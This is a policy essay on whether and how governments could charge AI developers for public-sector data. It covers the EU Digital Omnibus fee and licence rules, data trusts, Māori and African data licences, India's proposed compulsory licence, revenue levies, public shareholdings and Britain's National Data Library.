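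AI crawlers have added to the costs. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported that bots made about 35% of page views on its sites but caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, which are cheap to serve from copies stored nearby, while crawlers request many obscure pages that have to come from the central servers. Two months later the GLAM-E Lab, a research project on cultural collections, published a survey of 43 libraries, museums and similar institutions. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, and 27 of those 39 blamed bots collecting AI training data. The survey shows that some public collections have to spend money because companies copy them, but it is poor evidence of how common the problem is, because institutions with a crawler problem were more likely to answer.

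The cost of extra server capacity is an argument for charging companies, but only a small fee. The Open Data Directive already lets public bodies recover the marginal cost of supplying data, which seems to include server capacity. A fee that also covers the cost of producing the data needs a different justification.

One argument for charging companies comes from the model that Pollock used to defend free access. In that model, a fee causes a large economic loss when it drives many users away, and none when a user would buy at any likely price. A student is sensitive to price, but a developer that spends billions of dollars a quarter renting computing power would probably be almost unaffected by the price of a €50,000 dataset. If a public body could charge the developer and let the student in free, it would raise money and lose almost no use. Private data sellers already do something similar.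 The UK Government notes that many of them combine a free basic service with a paid one that offers better data or faster access.

A company's size is an imperfect guide to what it would pay for a particular dataset. For example, a small team at Google might want parliamentary records to improve speech recognition in Maltese, a project worth €20,000 to the company. If the fee for very large companies is €100,000, the team would drop the project. This would hardly affect Google, but Maltese speakers would miss out on better speech recognition.

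### What the EU proposal would allow

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. It would repeal the Open Data Directive and move its rules into the Data Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Most of the text on public data would stay the same. The two relevant changes concern "very large enterprises".

Article 32q(6) would let public bodies charge very large companies more than other users. Today an ordinary ministry may recover only marginal costs, such as copying files or removing names. Libraries, archives, state-controlled companies and bodies that must earn their own income can already charge more. Under the new paragraph, any public body could charge a very large company for collecting, producing and storing the data, plus "a reasonable return on investment". For a dataset that costs €1 million a year, with a return of 5%, the ceiling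 would rise from perhaps a few hundred euros to €1.05 million.

The draft does not make clear whether that ceiling applies to each company or to all of them together. It caps total income at cost plus a return for libraries and self-funding bodies, but its paragraph on very large companies has no such cap and requires only that charges be proportionate. An agency might therefore try to recover the same million from several companies, and a court would have to decide whether that was proportionate.

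Article 32r(4) would let public bodies set special licence conditions for the same companies. The recitals, which explain the purpose of a law, mention conditions on fees and on "the purposes of re-use". A ministry could presumably let a very large company use its reports for research but forbid it to train commercial models on them. The Commission also deleted a sentence requiring member states to encourage standard licences.

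The draft does not precisely define "very large enterprise". Public bodies would look at a company's economic power, its ability to acquire data and whether the Commission has designated it a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for big platforms. Lawmakers designed the gatekeeper label for services such as search engines and app stores, so a frontier developer might not have it, but the other two criteria could still apply.

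Some of the most useful data would stay free for everyone. The exemption covers publicly funded research data and what EU law calls high-value datasets, which include maps, weather observations, official statistics and company registers. Libraries do not have to provide their high-value datasets for free, and some self-funding bodies may wait up to two years before making theirs free. The new fees would therefore apply mostly to other material, such as ministry reports, court judgments and local council records. They would also apply to protected data, such as confidential business records, which companies may use only under controlled conditions.

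### Separating the fee from the licence

The Commission argues that offering every company the same terms for public data can strengthen those that are already dominant, because small companies struggle to use the data while a few very large ones have the infrastructure to profit from it on a huge scale. Open Future agrees with this diagnosis and is discussing new charging models with Europeana, the EU-funded portal for digitised culture. Keller supports higher fees, arguing that charging is already an accepted tool in open-data policy, while special licences would add complexity without a clear benefit.

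COMMUNIA's *The Digital Omnibus and open data* illustrates the harm with Wikimedia's projects. Wikidata, a free database of facts, accepts only material that anybody may use without conditions. Wikimedia Commons, its library of images and other media, accepts three standard licences, all of which let anyone use the files commercially. If a statistics office excluded Google from its licence, neither project could take the office's data, because Google could then download it from them. Combining data from several countries would also be harder, since each might impose different conditions.

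More than 30 organisations made the same case to the European Parliament in July, according to Open Future's *Civil Society Calls on the European Parliament to Protect Open Licenses* (2026). They accept that very large companies should contribute, and think a public body can charge different users different fees where it controls access by technical means, such as an API.

Members of the Parliament are divided over the licence terms:

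| Who | What they want for the special licence terms |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Allow them |
| Member states' draft of May 2026 | Allow them, also for state-controlled companies |
| Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, who drafted the lead committees' report | No change to the Commission's text |
| Brando Benifei, who drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion | Allow them, with protection for researchers, non-commercial users and open knowledge projects |
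| Socialists and Democrats, Renew, Greens, The Left | Delete them |
| European People's Party | Allow different prices, but no other special terms |

Benifei's compromise would make open licences the default but let public bodies set extra conditions for very large companies. This may not be workable. COMMUNIA's *JURI rapporteur tries to save open government data* (2026) argues that the two provisions cannot coexist, because a licence with conditions for particular users is no longer open. That is right by definition, but a public body could still publish most of its data under an open licence and reserve special terms for a few datasets. The practical conflict therefore depends on how many bodies use the exception.

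ΕΕΛΛΑΚ considers the lead committees well placed to agree on a text that protects open licences, because four groups want to delete the special terms and the People's Party wants to limit them to price. Such a text is less likely in the legal affairs committee, where only two members proposed strengthening the open-data rules and neither proposed removing the special terms.

Salla and Kaljurand do treat large companies differently when libraries digitise their collections. Their draft would limit exclusive digitisation agreements to ten years, or five if the partner is a gatekeeper, according to COMMUNIA's *Draft Digital Omnibus report* (2026). A library could renew an agreement only by showing that continued exclusivity was strictly necessary and in the public interest.

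### The state of the negotiations

Cyprus, which chaired the member states' talks in the first half of 2026, kept both powers in its draft of 29 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The draft also lets each country specify what counts as a very large enterprise. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026) records that Czechia objected in June and asked for a single approach across the Union. Its concern is reasonable, because a company that counted as very large in Germany but not in Ireland could have its Irish office collect any data that both countries held.

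A later draft came off the agenda of the member states' ambassadors in June because too few governments supported it (Tar, 2026, *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*). Ireland then took over the chair, and the governments settled their position on 21 October. The May draft is a guide to their thinking on fees and licences, but they negotiated for nearly five more months after it.

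The member states must now agree on a text with the Parliament. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, their priorities include the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies. Public-data fees are a minor part of the package, on which members of the lead committees alone tabled more than 1,800 amendments. In *Protect access to Europe's public sector data*, written while the proposal was in committee, EIFL expected adoption towards the end of 2026.

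### Copies from third parties

The proposal is hard to apply when anyone can pass the data on. Reda (2025) described this problem in *Non-CRA*, a post to an open-source mailing list, soon after the Commission published its text. Reda helped negotiate the Open Data Directive and was writing from GitHub, a software platform owned by Microsoft. The argument is sound, even though it comes from inside a corporate group that might have to pay.

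Suppose a ministry publishes a database of planning decisions under an open licence but charges very large companies €400,000 for it. A university downloads the database for free and posts a copy on its website, as the licence allows. A developer can then take the university's copy without breaking any rule, and the ministry has no claim against the developer. RECAP users already do something similar with filings from PACER.

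To close this route, the ministry would have to ban the university from passing the data to very large companies, and require everyone who gets it from the university to accept the same ban. Reda concludes that the Commission needs the special licence terms because the fee fails without them. COMMUNIA and Open Future want to keep the fee and drop the special terms, which makes sense only if the fee is for delivering the data. A public body that charged for the data itself under an open licence would depend on large companies choosing to pay.

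Restrictive licences would only partly solve the problem. They could not recall copies already in circulation, such as the government text in open corpora. Where judgments and statutes have no copyright, a licence can bind only the people who agreed to it. A small company might also download public data for free, clean it and sell it to a frontier developer. If the new licence did not forbid the sale, the income would go to the reseller instead of the public body.

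Reda fears that public bodies under financial pressure would abandon open licences in the hope of new income, and that this could end open government data in the EU. That seems too strong for high-value datasets, since the draft requires them to be published under arrangements compatible with open standard licences. It is more plausible for other datasets, where a city council with a budget gap might well prefer a restrictive licence, even if no large company ever paid for one.

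Large companies could also get better terms than everybody else. In a reply to Reda, Federico points out that the article does not require the special terms to be stricter. In the past, he writes, transport agencies gave live timetable data to Google while keeping it from others. A better deal for a large company would be hard to defend in court, because the rule's stated purpose is to correct imbalances, but somebody would first have to find out about the deal and sue.

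A charge that applied to AI companies wherever they got their copies, such as a levy, would not depend on controlling the data.

### Three ways to price a dataset

Suppose an agency spends €1.2 million a year on a dataset, and sharing it adds no further cost. Three large developers would each pay up to €1 million a year to use it, 40 small companies would pay up to €20,000 each, and 1,000 students, journalists and charities would pay up to €200 each. Together, these users value the dataset at €4 million a year.

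If access is free, everyone can use the data and taxpayers pay the whole cost. The data is worth €2.8 million more than it costs to produce.

A flat fee that recovers the cost would have to be €400,000, which only the three developers would pay. Everybody else would go without the data, and €1 million of value would be lost. A lower fee would not raise enough. At €20,000, the small companies would pay too, but the 43 customers would bring in only €860,000.

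If only the large developers have to pay the €400,000, the agency also breaks even, and nobody goes without the data. The total is the same as with free access, but the developers keep €1.8 million of the value instead of €3 million, and taxpayers save €1.2 million. With Pollock's weight of 0.8, that transfer counts as a gain of €240,000.

Now suppose that each developer can get a copy elsewhere. The copy is incomplete and out of date, so it is worth €850,000 to the developer instead of €1 million, and finding and checking it costs €50,000. That leaves €800,000, more than the €600,000 the developer would have after paying the agency. All three developers therefore take the copy. The agency earns nothing, and the developers end up with worse data than if the agency had charged nothing.

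The agency can still charge for the advantage of dealing with it directly, which is worth up to €200,000 to each developer. If it charged €180,000 for a complete and current feed, all three developers would pay, and the fees would cover 45% of its costs.

| Policy | Who uses the data | Fee income (€) | Left for taxpayers (€) | Value minus all costs (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free access | Everybody | 0 | 1,200,000 | 2,800,000 |
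| Flat fee of €400,000 | Three developers | 1,200,000 | 0 | 1,800,000 |
| €400,000 for large companies, no copies available | Everybody | 1,200,000 | 0 | 2,800,000 |
| €400,000 for large companies, copies available | Everybody, but developers use copies | 0 | 1,200,000 | 2,200,000 |
| €180,000 for large companies, copies available | Everybody | 540,000 | 660,000 | 2,800,000 |

In the last case, the fee the agency can charge depends on how inconvenient the copies are. The cost of producing the data is irrelevant to a developer with another source, so public bodies would often be unable to charge as much as the "reasonable return" in the EU proposal allows. An agency also has to guess these values. If it set the fee at €210,000, it would lose all three customers.

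The fee for large companies avoids one problem in the earlier market example, where a fixed charge on every developer drove two firms out and raised the price for users. Newcomers would pay nothing until they had grown large enough to be charged, and by then €180,000 should be a small part of their costs.

### What a public body can sell

ECMWF and Free Law Project already charge for fast or heavy access while leaving the data open. This works because their paying customers need current forecasts and judgments. A developer assembling a training corpus can use an old copy, so access fees would raise more from retrieval than from training, even if public text contributes most in training.

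EU law limits what public bodies can withhold. They must release frequently updated data, such as traffic readings, immediately after collection unless that would take disproportionate effort, and they must let others use it. A small company could legally pass such a feed to a large one. High-value datasets must be available free through an API, and as a bulk download where relevant, so COMMUNIA's suggestion of charging for APIs and bulk downloads would not work for those datasets without a change in the draft. For other data, public bodies could still charge for the volume of requests, guaranteed uptime, technical support and better-prepared files.

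A public body that relies partly on these fees would have a reason to keep its free service slow. Legislators could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum standard for free access, including how soon new data must appear. The finance ministry might also cut the body's grant by the amount it earned in fees, leaving the data no better funded than before.

Paid access can also push companies back to crawling. If the API costs €180,000 and the website is free, a developer may use a crawler to collect the pages one at a time, which puts more load on the servers than a bulk download would. The public body then has to block crawlers, and may block researchers and search engines by mistake. If its main problem is server costs, a free bulk file can be the cheapest solution.

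A developer that wanted records from 2,000 European municipalities might face 2,000 price lists, and the legal work of negotiating could cost more than the fees. The UK Government points out that users bear these transaction costs, but none of the money reaches the data's owner. A small municipality is also unlikely to have anyone who can calculate a "reasonable return" on its planning records or prove that a company is using them.

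Fees are easiest to enforce for protected data such as health records, because companies cannot legally get a copy from a third party. The public body has far less power to withhold statutes, judgments and published reports from companies that don't pay, because these are already public.

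## Data trusts, compulsory licences and public shares in AI profits

Data trusts and compulsory licences charge AI developers for using particular data, while levies and public shareholdings take part of a company's income or value, whatever its source. A trust or licence can raise money if someone can still withhold the data or if the law makes developers pay. Most public-sector text is already free and widely copied, so a levy is a more practical way to collect money for it. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue would raise only about $2 a year for each US resident, but the total would be nearly seven times what it cost to run PACER, the federal courts' online records system, in 2020.

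| Proposal | Who controls the data | What the developer gives | Who receives it | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' data trust | Trustees acting for the members | Whatever the trustees negotiate | The members, or causes they support | It does not get the members' data |
| National trust for training data | A public board | A percentage of revenue | Funds for artists and others whom AI affects | It can collect its own data, unless the law forbids that |
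| African language licences | The makers of the dataset | A fee or another benefit, depending on where the user is based | The language community | The makers have to sue |
| India's compulsory licence | Nobody, since owners cannot say no | A percentage of global revenue | Copyright owners | It owes the money by law |
| Levy | Nobody | A percentage of revenue | The government | The tax authority collects |
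| Tax paid in shares | Nobody | Part of the company | A public fund | The tax authority collects |

### Trusts that pool people's rights

In 2019 the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed that people pool their rights over personal data in trusts. A trustee manages property or rights for other people and has a legal duty to act in their interest. European law lets anyone ask a company for a copy of their personal data or, in some cases, demand that the company erase it. One person's request changes little, but a trustee acting for 100,000 people could negotiate terms with a company and, if the company refused them, exercise everyone's rights at once. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many trusts with different aims, so that people who wanted to support medical research and people worried about privacy could each find one that suited them.

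This design fits patient records much better than court judgments or weather data, because nobody has a personal right over a rainfall measurement.

Data trust pilots have produced more plans than working trusts. In 2018 and 2019 the Open Data Institute studied possible trusts for London city data and for data on the illegal wildlife trade and food waste, but the work ended in reports and recommendations. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed an "urban data trust" for information from sensors in a new district of Toronto, but dropped the whole project in 2020. In August 2026 Oderinwale and Kazlauskas wrote that governance with strong enforcement at scale was still underdeveloped.

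UK Biobank, a health charity, has achieved more, although it is not a data trust in Delacroix and Lawrence's sense. Drug companies paid to sequence its volunteers' genomes because they could not get the same samples and medical histories elsewhere.

### A public trust for training data

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a much larger trust. A national public body would copy text and images from the web, clean them and license the collection to commercial developers for a percentage of the revenue from their models. Its board would represent a range of social groups and report to the legislature. The income would go to funds for people AI might harm, including grants for artists, and could cover some of the trust's costs.

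The trust would also look for data that crawlers cannot reach. It could invite people to transfer their data from companies such as Google and Meta, or the government could order the companies to hand it over. A compulsory transfer would give the trust something scarce to sell, but it would also give a public body private information about millions of people. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a government might press the trust to release data for an intelligence agency's model.

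A developer could sign an agreement to use only the trust's data and then secretly add its own. One proposed check is to hide pairs of inputs and responses in the trust's data. A model trained on that data should give the planted response to each input, while other models almost never would. This could show that a developer used the trust's data, but not that the developer used nothing else.

The trust would look for outside data by repeating parts of the training. The developer would save the model's parameters at many points and record which data it used in between. The trust would start from one saved point, train on the recorded data and check whether the result was close to the next saved point. Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals between saved points and the developer used outside data in 20 of them. Repeating 50 intervals at random would cost about 5% of the original computing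 bill and have a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no method of choosing the intervals had a formal guarantee of security. They also found that the trust could do little to confirm which model a company was running on its own hardware if nobody outside the company had access to the final parameters.

### Why a trust has little to withhold

Even perfect checks would not give the trust much bargaining power, because developers can copy the web themselves. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on crawling infeasible, partly because researchers and archives also depend on crawling. Suppose the trust's version of web text is worth $1 billion to a developer, and the version the developer could collect itself is worth $980 million. The developer would pay the trust at most $20 million, plus whatever it saved on collecting and cleaning the text.

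The trust could offer other advantages, such as a label similar to Fair Trade, or permission to train on copyrighted pages. That permission could be valuable if courts decide that training is not fair use. Developers would not need it for American statutes and judgments, which have no copyright.

A law could instead require the trust's approval for any commercial model trained on web data. A developer that refused to pay would then lose the whole $1 billion of value, so the trust could charge much more. But that bargaining power would come from the law, and the government could raise the same money through a tax without copying the web or inspecting training runs. The best remaining reason for a trust is to let the public influence how companies use the data, which a tax would not do.

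### Te Hiku Media's Māori-language terms

Te Hiku Media, a charitable media organisation set up by tribes in the far north of New Zealand, uses licences mainly to keep control of its language tools. It calls them Kaitiakitanga licences, after a Māori concept of guardianship. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes the terms for its Papa Reo API, which handles tasks such as detecting speech. Users must sign a binding agreement before getting access. They may not use the API for surveillance or tracking, to build collections of Māori text or speech, or to mine Māori data.

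Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* keeps data that users submit under their own guardianship. With Te Hiku's permission, a New Zealand government lab has adopted a Kaitiakitanga licence as the default for content based on Māori knowledge, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. A public body can therefore publish such material without giving everyone the same broad permission to use it.

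The terms bind people who sign up for Te Hiku's tools, but a company can find Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI trained its speech-recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, as Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. It is unclear whether any of that audio came from Te Hiku.

In an attempt to undo this, a user named mmitchell on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, proposed working with Māori on how developers may use their data and retraining Whisper without the Māori recordings (*Māori language governance & removal*). Another user replied that only OpenAI had the data and could retrain the model, and suggested a setting that would stop Whisper from choosing Māori as the language of a transcript. The setting would hide the model's ability in Māori without removing what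 it had learned. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective rights, so a community has few ways to force a company to act.

### African licences that depend on the user

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) sets different terms depending on the income level of the user's country. The legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, with colleagues, designed it for African language data. According to *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026), users in countries the World Bank does not class as high-income get terms similar to an ordinary open licence. They must credit the source and share adaptations under the same licence. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit chosen by the dataset's owners, such as money, computing power or training for local researchers.

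In April 2026 the only dataset using NOODL was a collection of recordings in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. Tarkowski supports the experiment but thinks it is unclear whether a community could enforce the benefit clause. He also points out that the stricter terms did not apply to China. A large Chinese developer could therefore use the recordings on easier terms than a two-person start-up in Portugal.

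The rules for commercial use also need clarifying. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use, while *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, describes it as limited to certain markets.

Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, helped to create the Esethu licence. According to *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025), anyone may use the data for non-commercial research. Companies need a separate contract and must pay a fee, unless they are African. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. All the proceeds must fund new datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages.

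The first Esethu dataset contains ten hours of speech, recorded by eight isiXhosa speakers who were paid to read articles from *Vuk'uzenzele*, a South African government magazine. Further training an existing speech-recognition model on the recordings reduced the share of words it got wrong from 35.6% to 31%. The government receives no share of the licence fees. This seems reasonable, because the readers and engineers added the scarce part and the articles remain available to everyone.

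Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the ten hours to 893 within a year, but their stated assumptions do not support this. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% every quarter. At the same cost per hour, that would pay for only about 1.6 extra hours in the first year.

Communities can set terms like these for new recordings because they control the first copy, but funders can take that choice away. According to Tarkowski, organisations that pay for African datasets typically require their release under CC0, a standard tool for giving up all rights. An agency that wants a community to earn licence income would have to drop this requirement before the project starts.

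### India's compulsory licence

India's government has proposed a compulsory licence, which lets companies use protected works without permission if they pay a fee set by law. The proposal, set out in a working paper of 8 December 2025, would let developers train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that the working paper rejected a broad exception that would have made training free. The working paper also rejected voluntary licensing, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

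A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* explains that the collective's members would be copyright societies and similar organisations, one for each class of work, such as music or books. A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a percentage of global revenue from the AI system.

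Developers would owe nothing until they began to earn money from a model, which would protect start-ups still building a product. The licence would also spare them from negotiating with thousands of owners. But once a small company had customers, it would need to keep records and pay royalties, possibly at the same rate as OpenAI.

If other countries copied the scheme, charges based on global revenue would add up. A developer operating in 20 countries that each charged 1% of its worldwide revenue would owe 20% of that revenue, whereas charges of 1% on sales within each country could never total more than 1%.

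The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, objects to letting a government committee set the price. Its *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) argues that negotiation would produce a better price, that a single collecting body would have too much power over creators, and that the money might never reach them. It cites a labour welfare fund in which 52 billion rupees had been collected but not paid out.

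The objection about prices is weaker for small creators, because few developers would negotiate with someone who owns 50 blog posts. The risk that collected money will go unpaid is more serious. A percentage of revenue is easy to collect, but dividing it among millions of works raises the same attribution problem as the Shapley value.

The proposal has stalled. According to a news report republished by LexisNexis, a senior official had said that a second paper would follow in about two months and that the government would then probably amend the Copyright Act. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on 4 October that the second paper was still not ready.

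The Delhi High Court has issued an interim order in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. In *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, Srinivas and Vinu (2026) call it the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model infringes copyright, and a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. A Hindustan Times opinion article, *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), warns developers not to misread the order. If the final judgment allows developers to train on copyrighted work without paying, they will have little reason to support a licence that charges them for it.

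### Whether public bodies would earn royalties

Public bodies would probably earn little from India's scheme. The government owns the copyright in its departments' reports, so it might be able to claim a share of the royalties. But Indian law lets anyone reproduce court judgments unless the court forbids it, and the government publishes many datasets under an open licence. Private owners could argue that a public body has no claim to royalties for material it already gives away.

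The royalty is a percentage of revenue, so a developer might pay just as much even if much of its training text came from court judgments that are free to use. The collecting body could divide the whole sum among private owners, who would then be paid for some of the value that public text added.

A compulsory licence in the United States would pay nothing for federal documents and court opinions, and royalties for publicly funded articles would often go to journal publishers.

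### What a 1% levy would raise

Canada has long charged a levy on blank recording media such as CDs and given the money to musicians and other rights holders, without tracking which songs each buyer copies. A levy on AI revenue could work the same way. The government would not need to know what was in a training corpus, how much each document contributed, or whether the developer got a document from a court or from somebody else's copy. Chan and colleagues also note that a charge on revenue could begin immediately, while a windfall tax would have to wait for a system with a transformative economic impact.

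Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year if sales stay the same. At that level, a 1% levy on the company's worldwide sales would raise $678 million a year, or about $2 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

If the government wanted to reserve part of the money for public-sector material, it would again have to decide how much that material contributed. The corpora described earlier give very different answers:

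| Measure of the public share | Share | Amount a year | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus's government collection, as part of a 36-trillion-token corpus | 1.1% | $7.5 million | 2 cents |
| The same collection, as part of a 14-trillion-token corpus | 2.9% | $19.7 million | 6 cents |
| Court, patent and other government text used to train the Common Pile model | 8.4% | $57 million | 17 cents |
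| The same, plus research papers | 42.8% | $290 million | 85 cents |

The highest figure is nearly 40 times the lowest, and none of the figures describes Anthropic's corpus or measures what the text adds to a model.

Deciding what public data services need would be simpler. Running PACER cost about $100 million a year in 2020, so 15% of the levy could replace its fees and make federal court filings free for everyone. The Protein Data Bank's American operation cost about $7 million a year, or 1% of the levy. The money would do little for each resident if it were shared out, but it would greatly help the bodies that maintain public data.

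### Who would bear the cost

Developers would pass part of a levy on to users. In the earlier market example with three firms and no room for a fourth, a 1% levy on revenue raises the subscription price from 55 to about 55.30. The government collects 0.55 per subscription, so users pay a little over half and developers pay the rest. With stronger competition, developers would have less profit to absorb the cost, and users would pay more of it.

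A levy on revenue also applies to companies that lose money. It would have added $170 million to Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. A smaller company in the same position might have to close or sell itself to a larger rival.

Exempting the first $100 million of each company's annual revenue would protect most small developers and reduce Anthropic's bill by only $1 million a year. Companies might split themselves up to claim the exemption several times, so the law would have to treat firms with the same owner as one company.

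A levy on chips would raise more. NVIDIA's latest quarterly revenue is equivalent to $463 billion a year, and 1% of that is $4.6 billion. The levy would fall on the supplier that may hold much of the gain, although NVIDIA could raise its prices in response. It would also tax chips not used for language models, including those used for weather forecasting and medical research.

### Whether corporate tax is enough

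Corporate tax already gives the public a share of AI profits without anyone having to trace those profits to particular data. At the US federal rate of 21%, the tax on NVIDIA's operating profit of $77.5 billion in one quarter would be about $16 billion, before deductions and special rules for foreign income. That is 24 times what the 1% levy on Anthropic would raise in a year.

The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both reported operating losses in the third quarter. Because companies can usually use past losses to reduce tax on later profits, the two may pay little corporate tax for years while using public data. Supporters of a levy see this as a gap in the tax system. A defender of corporate tax can reply that a company with no profit has not yet gained anything for the government to share, and that its shareholders will owe tax if they sell their shares at a profit.

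Neither tax automatically helps the public bodies that supply the data. Corporate tax goes into the general budget, and a finance ministry could offset income from a levy by cutting those bodies' grants, as it could with access fees.

### Public shareholdings and wealth funds

If the public owned shares in AI companies, it could benefit from rising valuations before the companies made lasting profits. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American fund that would receive shares worth 2.5% of each large company's market value every year. The fund would also receive revenue from a land tax and make payments to all adult citizens.

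At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's share sale in November, a 2.5% stake would be worth $37.5 billion, or about $110 for each US resident. That is 55 times the yield of the 1% levy. If the company issued new shares worth 2.5% of the total to the fund every year and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22% of the company after ten years.

Paying in shares would save Anthropic's cash, but existing owners would bear the cost because each would own a smaller part of the company. New investors would expect their own stakes to shrink in the same way and offer less for their shares, so Anthropic would find it more expensive to raise money for computing power. The fund would also lose money if Anthropic's valuation fell, as the NHS trusts did with their shares in Sensyne.

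For the public to gain more than an ordinary investor would, its government has to receive shares as tax or in exchange for something the company needs, rather than buy them at the market price. In August 2025, for example, the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. A health service could similarly ask for shares in exchange for access to protected records.

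Ownership also creates a conflict of interest. If the government owned 22% of Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, its stake would be worth about $330 billion, and delaying an unsafe model could cost the government billions. Independent managers and non-voting shares would limit political interference in the company, but the government would still have a financial reason to regulate it lightly.

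A public wealth fund invests money or holds shares for residents. Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into one, and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. If the United States saved the $678 million annual levy for ten years and earned a 5% return, the fund would reach $8.5 billion. Paying out 4% of that each year would give each resident about $1, half of what they would get if the government distributed each year's levy immediately. However, the payments could continue after the levy ended.

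Alaska can charge oil companies because it owns the oil under state land and can refuse to let them drill. An AI wealth fund would instead depend on the power to tax, because a government cannot similarly withhold judgments and reports it has already published.

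## National data libraries and publicly built models

Some governments are trying to get more from public data by organising it themselves, and a few have paid for their own language models. Britain has relaunched its open data portal as a National Data Library, the EU is setting up data labs, and India runs a platform with nearly 14,000 datasets. The figures for the British and Indian platforms cover pages, datasets and downloads, but not what users gained. Switzerland trained an open model for a tiny fraction of what frontier developers spend, but the model is well behind their best.

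### Britain's National Data Library

The Labour Party promised a National Data Library in its 2024 manifesto but gave little detail about what it would be. Think tanks had ambitious plans for it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* proposed replacing slow, one-off approvals with a secure system for using linked datasets. A researcher could then have asked one body for school records linked to health records, for example.

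The library that opened in June 2026 is much more modest. It is a new version of data.gov.uk, the portal the government launched in 2010. Ian Murray, then the digital minister, told O'Malley in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is* that it was "essentially the top skin for what we've already got". The library links to data that public bodies publish on their own websites and holds none itself.

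Its staff have spent much of their time fixing broken links. Lanman and Panayotova (2026) report in *The National Data Library* that the team tested 250,260 links in June and found possible errors in 89,217. The team has since removed 60,818 broken links and fixed others, cutting the share of broken links from over 30% to about 7%. Working links also help AI developers, though crawlers may still miss figures inside downloadable files.

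*The National Data Library roadmap* (2026) rules out, for now, hosting data, providing tools for exchanging it or requiring departments to publish it. O'Malley considers the lack of enforcement power perhaps the biggest missed opportunity. Murray preferred persuasion, arguing that departments that share data will get cheaper and better services. That works when the department benefits, but the incentive is weaker when it has to clean up its records and the gain goes to a start-up or an AI developer.

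The UK's National Data Library has over £100 million in funding (UK government, *National Data Library*, 2026). Its advisory group of experts from industry, universities and civil society ended in September 2026, and the library is now part of the Government Chief Data Officer's wider work (UK government, *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group*, 2026). The group had no power to make decisions and its members had 12-month terms, so its end is weak evidence that the government has lost interest.

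### The January pilots

In January 2026 the government started five pilot projects. Three link information about people or care services, for example to find households that need help with energy bills. The public can benefit from these three without any AI company being involved.

The other two projects prepare public data for AI. In the first, researchers are testing how to convert Met Office data into formats that AI tools can use, so that a council could plan how much road grit to buy, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026). The second explores how to do the same for legal data from The National Archives, so that AI systems can give small businesses cheap legal guidance.

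The UK government estimates that failing to deal with legal problems costs smaller businesses £13.6 billion a year. If the legal project reduced that by 1%, businesses would save £136 million a year, more than the £100 million the government cites for the whole library. But chatbots can already answer many legal questions using statutes and judgments that are online. The project's benefit is only the additional savings from improving on those answers, which could be much less than 1% of the cost.

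### What Britain gives away and what it sells

O'Malley asked Murray whether the government had a rule for deciding which data should be free and which it should sell. "No, not yet," he replied. He said the library was developing one and that he wanted as much open data as possible. The consultancy Public Digital makes a similar criticism in *The National Data Library*, arguing that public bodies developed their policies separately and treat similar datasets very differently. Britain charges for its Postcode Address File, for instance, while the Netherlands and Denmark give theirs away.

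A separate project, the Creative Content Exchange, is testing a marketplace where AI developers can buy access to digitised collections. The Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026) lists the 12 participating institutions, including the Natural History Museum, the National Library of Scotland and the Victoria and Albert Museum. The exchange was still a pilot in July 2026, and UKRI's *Creative Content Exchange* sets a goal of commercial independence by 2030. A government official quoted by Pinsent Masons said the pilot would look for "unrealised economic value" in what public institutions hold.

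The institutions will find it easiest to sell material that developers cannot get elsewhere, such as unpublished scans or detailed catalogue records. Kew Gardens could charge for new, high-resolution images of its plant specimens. It would be harder to charge for an existing online photograph of an out-of-copyright painting, because the Court of Appeal's 2023 decision in *THJ v Sheridan* makes it doubtful that a faithful copy of such a work gets a new copyright.

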